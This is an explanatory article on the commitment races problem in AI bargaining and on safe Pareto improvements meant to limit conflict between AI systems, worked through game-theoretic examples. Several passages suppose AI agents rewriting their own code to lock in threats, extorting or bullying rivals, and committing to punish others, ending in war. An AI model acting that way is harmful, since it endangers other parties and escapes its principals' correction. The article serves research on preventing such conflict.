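# Safe Pareto Improvements and the Commitment Races Problem in AI Bargaining

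## Why agents that can bind themselves may race to commit

The commitment races problem can arise in bargaining between agents, whether people, states or AI systems, that can bind their own future behaviour in a way that others can see and believe. Such an agent may gain by fixing its demands before it learns what the others have fixed. If several agents do this, they may lock in demands that cannot all be met. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI safety researcher, named the problem in 2019. One proposed way to limit the damage is the safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off as before, whatever their original strategies would have produced. Interest in both ideas comes mainly from researchers who expect future AI systems to negotiate with one another over high stakes, and to make commitments that humans cannot, for instance by altering their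 own code.

### The game of Chicken

In Chicken, two drivers head toward each other, and each must either swerve or go straight. A payoff is a number that expresses how much a player values an outcome. The payoffs below are illustrative, with driver 1's listed first in each cell.

| | Driver 2 swerves | Driver 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1 swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Driver 1 goes straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

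A Pareto improvement is a change that makes no party worse off, and it is strict if at least one party gains. Moving from the crash to any other cell is a strict Pareto improvement, because both drivers gain. Among the other three cells, any move that helps one driver hurts the other, so no strict Pareto improvement exists and the drivers disagree about which cell is best.

An outcome is an equilibrium when neither player would gain by changing only their own choice. Chicken has two equilibria in which one driver goes straight and the other swerves. With these payoffs, it also has a third, in which each driver chooses at random with even odds and they crash one time in four. Equilibrium selection is the problem of which equilibrium the players will settle on when they prefer different ones. Each driver has to guess what the other will do, because going straight is the better choice only if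 the other driver is more than 50% likely to swerve. A worse crash raises that threshold. If each driver's payoff from a crash were −10 instead of 0, the threshold would be about 92%.

A credible commitment is a restriction on one's own future behaviour that others can see and believe will hold. Suppose driver 1 tears off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window while driver 2 watches. Driver 2 now gets 1 by swerving and 0 by driving straight, so driver 2 swerves. Driver 1 gets 4, and so benefits from having fewer options. This works only if driver 2 sees driver 1 throw the wheel away and can still steer.

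### From Chicken to a race

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, built a general argument on this trick. It applies to what he calls consequentialists, agents that choose their actions entirely by the expected consequences. Such an agent gives no weight to history, so if a rival's malice has left it with poor options, it still takes the best one. Kokotajlo concedes that the definition is fuzzy, but it excludes anyone who would refuse a demand because of how the demand came about.

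Kokotajlo calls consequentialists in this sense both bullies and cowards, because they make threats when they expect the victim to yield without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats when resisting would leave them worse off. Concern for reputation usually limits this behavior. For example, even a consequentialist student won't hand over lunch money if doing so invites much more bullying later. Reputation stops restraining them when the stakes of a single encounter are high enough, or when reputation matters little.

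Between two such agents, the first to commit gains, because the other takes the commitment as given and adapts to it, as driver 2 adapts to the missing steering wheel. The same holds for dividing a pie and for extortion, where the would-be victim can gain the advantage by credibly committing not to give in. Kokotajlo adds that repeated dealings need not help, citing the folk theorem, a game theory result that almost any division can be stable in a repeated game if the players punish departures from it. The theorem leaves many stable outcomes possible without itself favouring whoever commits first, but an early commitment is one way to settle which outcome everybody expects.

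Which agent commits first depends mainly on which commitments each knows of when it chooses, rather than on clock time. An agent that binds itself on Tuesday can still be first against one that binds itself on Monday, if the Monday agent predicted the Tuesday commitment and adjusted to it. This could matter a good deal for AI systems, since one might learn about another by reading its code or simulating it, without exchanging messages. Some theorists think agents could even strike bargains this way with no causal contact, which they call acausal trade. Kokotajlo considers that setting especially dangerous because others would in effect be watching an agent think, so it could not bluff and would be under constant pressure to commit before thinking further.

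An agent in this position has good reasons to wait, since more thought would teach it more about game theory, the world and its counterparts. But more thought may also reveal a rival's commitment, to which a consequentialist will then submit, and while the agent waits, others have no commitment from it to adapt to. Kokotajlo expects agents to weigh these motives and still commit much sooner than would otherwise be best. He compares their situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either passing or ending the game by taking the larger part of a growing pot. Both do better if they keep passing, but each has a reason to take before the other does. This argument gives agents a reason to commit early but doesn't establish how strong that reason is. Its strength would depend on how many counterparts are likely to learn of a commitment and how readily they yield.

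In the game of Chicken, the worst outcome is for both drivers to throw out their steering wheels. Two agents' commitments count as simultaneous if each agent commits without knowing of the other's commitment, even if they commit years apart.

### Two fairness standards that collide

This can happen even if neither party is greedy. Kokotajlo imagines two artificial general intelligences (AGIs), systems with broadly human-level abilities or better, that think for a while about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as its threshold. When they meet many years later, their commitments lock them into war.

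Both solutions are well-known formulas for a fair division. Nash's solution picks the outcome that maximises the product of the two players' gains over what they get if they disagree. Kalai and Smorodinsky's picks the best outcome at which the ratio of the players' gains equals the ratio of their largest possible gains. The two solutions can pick different outcomes, as an example with illustrative numbers shows. Suppose player 1 receives a payoff u₁ between 0 and 10, player 2 receives at most min(5, 10 − u₁), and both receive 0 if they disagree.

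- **Nash.** While u₁ is below 5, player 2 can have 5, and the product 5u₁ grows with u₁. Above 5 the product is u₁(10 − u₁), which shrinks. The maximum lies at (5, 5).
- **Kalai-Smorodinsky.** Player 1 could at best get 10 and player 2 could at best get 5, so player 1 should gain twice as much as player 2. Setting 10 − u₁ = u₁/2 gives about (6.67, 3.33).

The two formulas disagree only because player 2's payoff is capped, and there is a reasonable case for each. Without the cap, both give (5, 5). The cap doesn't change the result of Nash's formula, because it only removes outcomes that the formula would not have selected. It does change the Kalai-Smorodinsky result, which depends on the most each player could get, because it halves that maximum for player 2.

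If each player commits to the standard that favours it, player 1 demands 6.67 and player 2 demands 5. The demands total 11.67, but only 10 is available, so both get 0. Player 1 would have got 5 by accepting Nash's division, and player 2 would have got 3.33 by accepting the other. The players lose the whole 10 because they disagree over 1.67, and if they have also committed to punishing bullies, they will do worse than 0.

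### Objections Kokotajlo answered, and how sure he was

Kokotajlo argues that advanced AIs could still commit foolishly, even though a human reader can see the crash coming and think of a better commitment. Agents face pressure to commit early, before they have become wise. At that moment they may be less clever, at least in the ways that matter, than the humans who now analyse the problem. He adds that even a wiser system could make mistakes that nobody has anticipated.

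Another response is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among humans. Kokotajlo doubts that this carries over to AIs. A human can rarely make a lifelong commitment at will, while an AI might do so by changing its code, and others might find that commitment easier to verify. Some AIs may be hard to retaliate against, and reputation may restrain AIs less, partly because their threats could be more devastating. He adds that people do fight and threaten one another, especially under anarchy, and that AI developers should aim for something better than the human record. His weakest reply is to the suggestion that an AI gullible enough to fall for "commit now, before the others do" would fall for many silly arguments and so be harmless. He hopes this is right but would not count on it.

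Kokotajlo opened the post by describing its claims as strong, vaguely stated and weakly held. He denied that disastrous commitments were the default outcome. He said he was not certain that the problem was a big one, but that he would not be surprised if solving bargaining proved more important than giving AIs the right values. In a note dated September 2020, he expressed more concern and called the problem one of the most important things to be thinking about.

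### Whether capable agents would escape

If sufficiently capable agents avoid commitment races on their own, there is little for anyone else to do. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, therefore set out several conditions that must hold for technical work on such conflict to be effective. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), by Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, discusses the main reasons people give for expecting capable agents to avoid these races.

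The simplest of these reasons is that conflict is wasteful, so intelligent agents will find a settlement that both prefer. DiGiovanni answers that a strategy can be the best available given what an agent knows when it chooses, and still turn out badly for everyone. In the Chicken table, a driver who thinks the other is 60% likely to swerve expects a payoff of 2.4 from going straight and 2.2 from swerving. If both drivers hold that belief, both go straight and crash, even though each chose the better option given its belief.

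Greater intelligence solves collective action problems more reliably than bargaining problems. In a collective action problem such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players agree on a better outcome and lack only a way to reach it. Agents that can read each other's code can solve this by each promising to cooperate if the other does. In a bargaining problem, the players disagree about which good outcome to aim for, and the obstacle is another agent whose abilities may have grown just as fast. DiGiovanni sees no obvious guarantee that greater capability will solve such problems.

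A more specific proposal is to commit to a fair demand and to reject unfair ones with a probability that rises with how unfair they are. DiGiovanni calls this the Fair Policy and cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, as someone who reasons this way. Suppose two agents divide 10 dollars and the second considers 5 fair. If the first demands 6, the second accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, and if the first demands 9, with a probability slightly below 5/9. In both cases the first expects slightly less than 5, so it gains nothing by asking for more. An agent that follows this policy therefore never makes unfair demands profitable and doesn't need to rush to commit first.

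The Fair Policy makes greed unprofitable if the other agent is paying attention to it. If the other agent has already committed to demanding 6, the policy still ends in mutual loss about one time in six, and if it has committed to demanding 9, almost half the time. DiGiovanni argues that the policy solves the problem only if nearly all capable agents adopt it or the other agent chooses its own policy as a best response, and he considers neither safe to assume. An agent using the Fair Policy deliberately refuses to adapt to the other agent, to avoid being exploited, and the other agent may refuse for the same reason. Agents that share a decision theory could still choose different policies, because they could model the situation differently or attend to different evidence about each other. The effectiveness of a bargaining policy also depends on which agents one expects to meet, and different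 AIs may have learned from different populations.

All of this assumes that the agents share a standard of fairness. If they do not, two agents that follow the Fair Policy will punish each other. In the example with the capped payoff, player 1 would reject player 2's demand for 5 about one time in three, and player 2 would reject player 1's demand for 6.67 about one time in four.

The other main hope rests on updatelessness. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best from its starting beliefs, even when facts it has since learned make a different action look better. It can therefore act as though it had made a wise commitment long ago, even if it didn't think of that commitment at the time. If so, it seems to have no need to rush, because it can later do whatever a wiser version of its past self would have committed it to do.

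DiGiovanni accepts part of this. If the agent can be updateless at the critical moment, and can convince others that it will be, updatelessness may save it from commitments it would make only out of ignorance, such as one made before it had heard of another impartial way to divide things. He calls these big assumptions. Even if they hold, the agent still has a reason not to let its demand depend on the other's, because a rival can exploit that dependence. Two updateless agents who both reason this way are back in simultaneous Chicken, each going straight to the extent that its starting beliefs predict that the other will swerve. Those beliefs need not match. Kokotajlo had already described becoming updateless as making a bunch of commitments all at once, which gives agents a reason to become updateless early.

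As defenders of updatelessness point out, it never requires an agent to avoid learning anything. But an agent that knows exactly what its rival has demanded must still decide whether its action should depend on that knowledge. Letting it depend on the demand helps the agent avoid a crash but allows the rival to steer it, while ignoring the demand preserves the agent's influence at the risk of a crash. Which is better depends on what other agents are like, and the agent must judge that from beliefs it formed before finding out.

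An April 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, disputes the premise that agents are under time pressure. It argues that an agent's main deadline is the moment when it simulates a rival and reads the rival's commitment. Until then, the agent can think as long as it likes before binding itself to a roughly even split with modest penalties for overreach. In the post's example, two agents that each claim 51% of a pie end up with 47% each, so they lose 6% of the pie rather than all of it. Within days, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its commitment and yield to any rival that made itself immovable without foreseeing that exception. This seems to have no downside, since the exception cannot encourage rivals who did not foresee it. But if agents adopt it, rivals again gain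 by committing stubbornly without thinking ahead, and the race may resume. The author still thought that graded penalties could keep small overlaps from escalating.

None of these replies shows that races are likely. DiGiovanni expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, because fair demands are less risky than aggressive ones and a wider range of counterparts accept them, but he thinks the usual arguments for this are stated with more certainty than is justified. Kokotajlo's argument also applies only to consequentialists, and by his definition an agent that resists extortion on principle is not one. The more such agents a would-be bully expects to meet, the less it gains by committing early to an aggressive demand. Still, an agent that never yields can be harmed by one that committed to a threat before knowing whom it would face.

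Much therefore depends on what AI systems are like when they first make binding, high-stakes decisions, which may be well before they reach their full ability. DiGiovanni points out that skill at other problems, including collective action problems, does not imply skill at avoiding commitment races. He also worries that the humans who build and instruct early systems could make poor decisions about commitments and lock them in before any wiser successor can influence them.

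## How a safe Pareto improvement changes the game

A safe Pareto improvement makes a clash in a game like Chicken less harmful while leaving each side with the same reasons to demand or to yield. It does not settle who should give way. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) introduced the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* with a story about two countries that let others bargain for them.

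### The Demand Game

Aliceland and Bobbesia both want a desert that holds oil. Each country can send its military or only its leader, and it can either demand the desert or refrain. The four possible actions are demand with military (DM), refrain with military (RM), demand with leader (DL) and refrain with leader (RL). Aliceland's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Bobbesia DM | Bobbesia RM | Bobbesia DL | Bobbesia RL |
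|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland DM** | −5, −5 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Aliceland RM** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Aliceland DL** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland RL** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both armies demand the desert, the countries fight a devastating war. If only one country has an army ready, it invades the other. RM therefore strictly dominates DL and RL, meaning that it gives a country more than either would, whatever the other country does. Removing the two leader actions leaves the four cells at the top left, which form a game of Chicken.

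Each of the two parliaments is a principal that appoints a delegate to play this game for it. The delegate is a commission whose judgment the parliament trusts more than its own. By default, each parliament tells its delegate to play as well as it can. Even brilliant delegates may then both choose DM, because they still face the equilibrium selection problem.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's improvement changes the instructions in two ways. Both parliaments tell their delegates to choose only between DL and RL. They also tell them to value (DL, DL) at −5, as if it were war, although the principals' own payoff there is 1. The delegates now play this game:

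| | Bobbesia's delegate DL | Bobbesia's delegate RL |
|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland's delegate DL** | −5, −5 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland's delegate RL** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

These numbers match the military game cell for cell, so each delegate has the same reasons to demand with a leader as it did with an army. If the delegates would have gone to war, they now play (DL, DL), and each country gets 1 instead of −5. In the other three cases, each country gets what it would have got anyway.

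Changing the delegates' payoff matters as much as removing the armies. If the delegates valued (DL, DL) at its true payoff of 1, each would do better by demanding than by refraining, whatever the other did, so both would demand and each country would get 1. The change would then not be safe, because a country whose delegate would have won the desert by default would get 1 instead of 2.

### The definition and its two assumptions

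Call the original game Γ, and write Π(Γ) for the outcome that the delegates reach when told to play it. A subset game Γˢ keeps some or all of each player's actions and may give the delegates different payoffs. With u standing for the principals' own payoffs, Γˢ is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) on Γ if

u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ)) with certainty,

where the inequality holds for every player. The SPI is strict if at least one player also has a positive probability of gaining. Both sides of the inequality use the principals' original payoffs, so nobody can create an SPI merely by making the delegates easier to please.

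To prove that a game meets this definition, one needs to know something about how delegates behave in different games. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume two things:

- **Removing strictly dominated actions changes nothing.** Delegates never play such actions, and they play the rest of the game as they would have if those actions had never existed.
- **Delegates play isomorphic games isomorphically.** Two games are isomorphic if relabelling the actions turns one into the other, up to a change in the zero point and scale of each player's payoffs. If neither game contains strictly dominated actions, delegates make corresponding choices in both.

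The first assumption reduces the Demand Game to its military part, and the second matches DM with DL and RM with RL. Since no match leaves either country worse off, the new game is an SPI. It is strict if there was any chance of war.

Game theorists rarely question the first assumption, but it becomes implausible if the delegates can make further commitments of their own or if they play the game repeatedly. For example, defecting strictly dominates cooperating in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, but players who meet repeatedly may have good reason to cooperate.

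The second assumption is more open to dispute. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that people often coordinate on focal points, options that stand out because of their labels or context. So two games with identical payoffs might turn out differently. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that any context that matters belongs in the description of the game. The assumption would then either not apply or require carrying the context over along with the actions. They do not formalise context, and they assume that it does not affect decisions.

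This reply protects the theorem by limiting it to fewer cases. A human delegate might find it hard to fear a diplomatic standoff as much as a war, even if their pay depended on the outcome. If Aliceland's delegate bargained more aggressively as a result, Bobbesia could lose the desert in cases where it would otherwise have won it.

### Why nobody needs probabilities

The principals would find it hard to estimate how often their delegates would go to war and then agree on something better than the average outcome. They delegated because they could not evaluate the game well themselves, and no generally accepted method exists for predicting which equilibrium players will reach. They may also disagree. If Aliceland and Bobbesia each expect to win the desert, each expects a payoff of 2, which no agreement can give them both. They would also have an incentive to exaggerate their confidence.

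An SPI avoids the problem because it leaves each player at least as well off as under the default in every case. Aliceland and Bobbesia may disagree about how likely war is, but both can see that the new game is no worse for them.

However, requiring safety can rule out agreements that would benefit both principals on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a game in which the delegates might reach payoffs of (4, 0) or (0, 4), while the principals could instead agree on (3, 3). If the first two outcomes are equally likely, each principal averages 2 by default and would get 3 from the agreement. The agreement is still not an SPI, because whichever outcome it replaces, one principal gets 3 instead of 4.

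### Making the instructions conditional

If Aliceland left its army at home unconditionally, Bobbesia could tell its delegate to use the military and would get 5, while Aliceland would get −5. Each country's instruction must therefore take effect only if the other gives the matching instruction.

Players can arrange this through a program game, in which each player submits a program that reads the other players' programs and then picks an action. The programs form a program equilibrium if no player can gain by changing only their own. The mutual promise to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma can work this way if each player submits a program that cooperates when the other program is identical and defects otherwise.

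Oesterheld and Conitzer add an instruction that lets a program hand a game over to the delegate. In the Demand Game, both countries can submit the same program, which has the delegate play the DL–RL game if the other country's program is identical and plays DM otherwise. A country that submits a different program faces an invading army and gets at most 0, by choosing RM. If it submits the same program, it gets 0, 1 or 2.

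Their Theorem 1 generalises this to any SPI. It requires that default play give each player, on average, at least its threat point, which is the lowest payoff the others can force on a player who responds as well as possible. A player who deviates gets its threat point, which is no better than the default, and the default is no better than the SPI. The theorem shows that the arrangement is stable once everyone has adopted it, but not that each side would choose to adopt it.

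The same arrangement could run on contracts that refer to each other, or on smart contracts, which are publicly verifiable programs on a blockchain. Some SPIs need a commitment from only one side. In one of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, two robots share a resource and must agree on which of two projects to pursue. Robot 1 would by default try to steal the resource, so Robot 2 guards it, which leaves both worse off. Robot 1's owner can commit to forbidding theft and adjust the robot's payoffs so that the dispute over projects stays the same. Robot 2 then has no reason to guard the resource.

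### How hard such improvements are to find

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether a game has an SPI that follows from their two assumptions is NP-complete, even with two players. A proposed solution is quick to check, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case. The problem is hard because, after removing the dominated actions, one must match each remaining action with an action of the original game so that no outcome gets worse for anyone. The number of possible matchings grows very fast with the number of remaining actions.

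The problem becomes easier if the delegates can play with token strategies, which are labels with no effect of their own. The principals agree beforehand on what each combination of tokens will lead to, which can be a lottery over outcomes of the original game. They might say, "play as if you were choosing between DM and RM, but if you both pick DM, we will both refrain." They can replace one bad outcome and leave the rest alone, so they no longer need a ready-made harmless copy of the whole game. If they know which outcomes the delegates might reach, they only have to check whether any of those can be improved for one player without hurting another. This check takes polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the size of the game.

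Such a replacement must not change what the other outcomes are worth. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that this condition could fail in Chicken, where a driver wins admiration for accepting a serious risk.

### Surrogate goals and simulated conflict

The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems, defines SPIs more broadly in its April 2026 research agenda. Under its definition, an SPI can be any safe change to how agents bargain, not only a new game for their delegates. This definition covers two proposals that look quite different from the Demand Game.

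The first is the surrogate goal, proposed by the researcher Tobias Baumann. This is a goal added to an agent so that threats target it instead of what the agent's principal cares about. Suppose an extortionist might threaten to burn down a company's warehouse. The company could build its AI negotiator to care as much about preventing the deletion of a worthless file as about preventing the fire. If the extortionist threatens the file and then deletes it, the company loses nothing of value.

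The extortionist will keep threatening the warehouse unless it prefers the substitute target, the file. The agent must therefore be as likely to give in to a threat against the file as to an equally credible threat against the warehouse, and carrying out the threat against the file should cost the extortionist slightly less. Suppose, for example, that the extortionist demands 100, the agent gives in 40% of the time under either threat, and carrying out the threat costs 10 for the warehouse and 9 for the file. The extortionist then expects 34 from threatening the warehouse and 34.6 from threatening the file. The company still pays as often as before but no longer loses warehouses.

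If the extortionist doubts that the agent cares about the file, a larger saving can compensate it for the risk. The agent also does not need to change its values deeply, because a reliable policy of conceding just as often would have the same effect. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes the Demand Game as something like a surrogate goal on both sides, because both delegates treat a harmless standoff as if it were war.

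In simulated conflict, the agents bargain as they originally would have. If bargaining fails, they simulate the war instead of fighting it, and honour the result. The loser still loses whatever was at stake, but neither side suffers the destruction. This is one use of a renegotiation program, which keeps an agent's original demands but moves to an agreed better outcome if those demands are incompatible with the other side's. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions single combat between champions as a possible historical precedent, but cautions that the comparison has important limits.

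### Promises that others can check afterwards

The Demand Game solution works only if each country believes that the other's delegate treats (DL, DL) as war. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, argue that this requires each country to see in detail how the other's delegate makes decisions, which may be impossible if the decision-makers are people with a stake in the result. They therefore study promises that others can check by watching what happens in the game. Courts or concern for reputation could enforce such promises.

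One option is disarmament, in which players promise not to use certain actions. Deciding whether a game has an SPI of this kind is again NP-complete. Another option is a token game that the players play themselves, with their real preferences. They write their tokens on paper, reveal them at the same time, and then take the actions they promised for that combination.

Because nobody's preferences have changed, the token game's real payoffs must have the same structure as the original game's. Sauerberg and Oesterheld illustrate this with two countries that dispute a seaway. By default, a naval clash gives each country −10. If one country sends its navy and the other only makes an announcement, the first gets 5 and the second gets 0. The token game turns every payoff v into 0.6v + 2, so the winner still gets 5, the loser now gets 2, and a clash gives each country −4 instead of −10. (The paper's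 table gives −5.5 for the clash, which does not fit the formula.) The countries cannot make the clash harmless, as Aliceland and Bobbesia could, because they would then have less reason to avoid it.

If an SPI of this kind exists, it can be found in polynomial time, but many games have none. In ordinary Chicken, an outcome in which one driver wins can't be made better for either driver without hurting the other, so both of the outcomes with a winner must keep their payoffs. A formula of the form mv + b that leaves two different payoffs unchanged leaves every payoff unchanged, so the crash stays just as bad.

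### Adding side payments

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) avoids this limit by letting the players pay each other. Its main example is a game of Chicken in which player 2 can also concede.

| | Player 2 dares | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **Player 1 swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

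Player 2 always does better by swerving than by conceding, so by default it never concedes. But conceding produces a total payoff of 8, while the best total among the other outcomes is 6. The players can use this option to build a token game in which every payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5.

| | Player 2 token dare | Player 2 token swerve |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 token dare** | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| **Player 1 token swerve** | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

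If at least one player picks the swerve token, player 2 concedes in the real game and player 1 pays compensation. For example, if only player 1 picks the dare token, it receives 8 and pays 3, so the payoffs are (5, 3). If both pick the dare token, they hold a lottery with a 5/12 chance of a real crash and a 7/12 chance that both swerve, for an average payoff of −2 each.

Every outcome in the new game is at least as good for both players as the matching outcome in the original, and the incentives are unchanged. In both games, daring is better than swerving only if the other player has a more than 5/6 chance of swerving. A player who would have dared in the original game should therefore also dare in the new one.

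Payments cannot help if every outcome except the crash already has the highest possible total, as in the same game without the option to concede. For such cases, Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose selling a security to an outsider. If both players pick the dare token, they avoid the real crash but pay the outsider 24, which leaves them as badly off as a crash would have. The outsider buys the security in advance, and the players split the money, which they keep whatever happens. If the outsider expects each player to dare one time in six, the security is worth 24/36, or about 0.67. Only the outsider needs probabilities for this, since it is making an ordinary bet.

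### How often the methods work

To compare these methods, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3×3 to 9×9, drawing every payoff uniformly between 0 and 1. They removed strictly dominated actions and checked whether each method could produce an SPI. As a baseline, they included agreements on a single joint plan that is at least as good for both players as anything that could happen by default.

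| Method | Games with an SPI | Games in which both players can gain |
|---|---|---|
| Single joint plan | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Delegates with altered payoffs | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Delegates with altered payoffs, plus side payments | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| Token game | 9.0% | 8.1% |
| Token game with side payments | 46.3% | 13.3% |

Side payments make token games about five times as widely applicable, but most of the increase comes from games in which only one player can gain, which make up 33% of all games. Such an SPI harms nobody, but it gives the other player no positive reason to take part. Among games in which both can gain, token games with payments apply to only slightly more games than altered payoffs with payments.

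The results were similar with normally distributed payoffs, and a stronger rule for removing dominated actions raised the figure for token games with payments to 51.6%. Random payoffs are useful for comparing methods but provide little evidence of how often real disputes allow an SPI, because a random game may lack the costly conflict that both sides of a typical dispute would like to avoid. The model also assumes that players can transfer value without loss and never run out of money.

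Payments also make the players more likely to disagree about which SPI to use. The two players could both gain but preferred different SPIs in 0.2% of games with altered payoffs alone, compared with 8.4% with token games and payments. Players who cannot agree on an SPI may end up with none.

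## Whether each side would choose to take part

A safe Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off than their original strategies would have, but an agent may still refuse it. The agent must decide before it knows what its counterpart will demand, and its decision could influence that demand.

### Reasons to refuse

The Center on Long-Term Risk identifies three risks of taking part, one of which is that a counterpart that also takes part will bargain harder. Suppose two AIs are dividing a pie worth 10, and a war would leave each with −5. One can settle for 5, or demand 8 and fight if the other refuses. Demanding 8 is better only if the other is more than about 77% likely to yield. If an SPI replaces the war with an outcome worth 0 to each, the threshold falls to 62.5%. The SPI improves the result of any given pair of demands, but it may also tempt the counterpart to demand 8 instead of 5.

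An agent can guard against higher demands by taking part in a safe Pareto improvement only with counterparts whose demands do not rise as a result. This precaution does not protect it from counterparts that stay out, which might see a willingness to take part as a sign of softness and demand more from any agent that shows it.

The remaining risk is the SPI selection problem, in which the parties insist on different SPIs. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2024), in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, give the example of two parties that could hold a lottery for a territory instead of fighting over it. One accepts only a lottery that matches its chance of winning the war, and the other accepts only even odds. If war is destructive enough, both prefer either lottery to fighting, yet they fight unless one accepts the other's lottery. Oesterheld and Conitzer,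 who named the problem, suggested that a player could accept whichever SPI the other side demands, as long as no further safe improvement on it exists. This avoids the conflict but lets the other side choose the SPI.

### Players who have beliefs about each other

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) looks for conditions under which agents would take part despite these risks. Each player, unlike Oesterheld and Conitzer's principals, has probabilistic beliefs about the program its counterpart will submit and chooses the program with the highest expected payoff given those beliefs. The players submit their programs simultaneously and know each other's payoffs.

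The players' programs and beliefs form a subjective equilibrium if each program is the best choice given its own player's beliefs. That is, player i's program pᵢ maximises the expected value of Uᵢ(pᵢ, pⱼ) under βᵢ, where Uᵢ is player i's payoff and βᵢ is player i's probability distribution over the counterpart's program pⱼ. Unlike an ordinary equilibrium, a subjective equilibrium allows both players to be wrong about each other, so it can describe a clash.

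DiGiovanni and colleagues illustrate this with the Scheduling Game. Two principals let AI assistants negotiate a meeting time, and the meeting takes place only if both assistants pick the same slot.

| | Player 2: slot 1 | Player 2: slot 2 | Player 2: slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: slot 1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: slot 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: slot 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

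Each player could submit a stubborn program, which always picks that player's favourite slot, or a flexible program, which picks the favourite slot unless the counterpart's program is stubborn, in which case it yields. Suppose player 1 thinks that player 2 will submit one of these two. A stubborn program then gives player 1 a payoff of 3 if player 2 is flexible and 0 if player 2 is stubborn, while always picking slot 2 gives player 1 a payoff of 1 in both cases. The stubborn program is therefore the better choice if player 1 thinks the probability that player 2 is flexible is above one third. If player 2 thinks the same about player 1, both submit stubborn programs and the result is (0, 0). Being able to read each other's code does not help, because a stubborn program picks the same slot whatever the other program's code is.

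### The renegotiation program, line by line

A renegotiation program contains the program that the player would otherwise have submitted, known as its default program. It also contains a renegotiation function, which assigns to every outcome a replacement that is at least as good for both players. In the Scheduling Game, the function might replace every clash with a meeting in slot 3. The program runs as follows:

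1. It checks whether the counterpart's program is also a renegotiation program.
2. If so, it works out what the two default programs would do against each other.
3. It applies both players' renegotiation functions to that outcome and compares the results.
4. If the results match, it plays its part of the replacement.
5. If they differ, it does what its default program would have done against the other default program.
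6. If the counterpart's program is not a renegotiation program, it runs its default program against that program.

If both stubborn players add this procedure with the slot 3 rule, they each get 1 instead of 0. Their demands have not changed.

DiGiovanni and colleagues find that, under one assumption, adding renegotiation never lowers a player's payoff. If the counterpart would renegotiate to the same replacement, the player does at least as well as before. If not, the player falls back on its default program. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that the counterpart then responds just as it would have responded to the default program alone, so the player loses nothing. They further assume that an indifferent player will add renegotiation.

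The SPI selection problem remains. If player 1's function replaces a clash with slot 1 and player 2's function replaces it with slot 2, the results in step 3 differ, and the players again get (0, 0).

### Accepting a set of outcomes

DiGiovanni and colleagues' partial solution, conditional set-valued renegotiation, lets each program accept a set of outcomes. If both programs are of this type, each works out the default outcome as before and then checks whether the two sets overlap. If they do, a shared rule called a selection function picks an efficient outcome from the overlap, meaning that no other outcome in the overlap would help one player without hurting the other. If they do not, the default outcome stands.

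The players can randomise between slots, so intermediate payoffs are possible. For example, a coin toss between slots 1 and 2 has an expected payoff of (2, 2). Player 1 can accept (3, 1) together with every outcome that is no better for either player. It then gets 3 if player 2 also accepts (3, 1), and it can still gain if player 2 accepts only outcomes that give player 1 less.

Both players must use the same selection function. DiGiovanni and colleagues expect them to be indifferent about which one, much as they would be between programming languages, because each player can adjust its set so that any given outcome results under any selection function.

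Each player's set of accepted outcomes can also depend on how the other player chooses its set. This matters because accepting more outcomes can leave a player worse off. Suppose both players already accept (2, 0.8), and player 1 considers also accepting (1, 1). If player 2 accepts (1, 1) too, the selection function might pick it over (2, 0.8), and player 1 would get 1 instead of 2. A conditional program can avoid this by accepting (1, 1) only against counterparts where doing so doesn't harm player 1.

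### The guarantee

The Pareto meet minimum (PMM), a concept from the economist Matthew Rabin, gives each player its lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes. In the Scheduling Game, the efficient outcomes are slot 1, slot 2 and lotteries between them. Player 1's lowest payoff among these is 1, in slot 2, and player 2's is also 1, in slot 1. The PMM is therefore (1, 1), the same payoffs as in slot 3.

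Suppose the two programs would otherwise reach an outcome a. DiGiovanni and colleagues have player i add to its set every outcome ã for which

uᵢ(ã) ≥ max{uᵢᴾᴹᴹ, uᵢ(a)} and uⱼ(ã) = max{uⱼᴾᴹᴹ, uⱼ(a)}.

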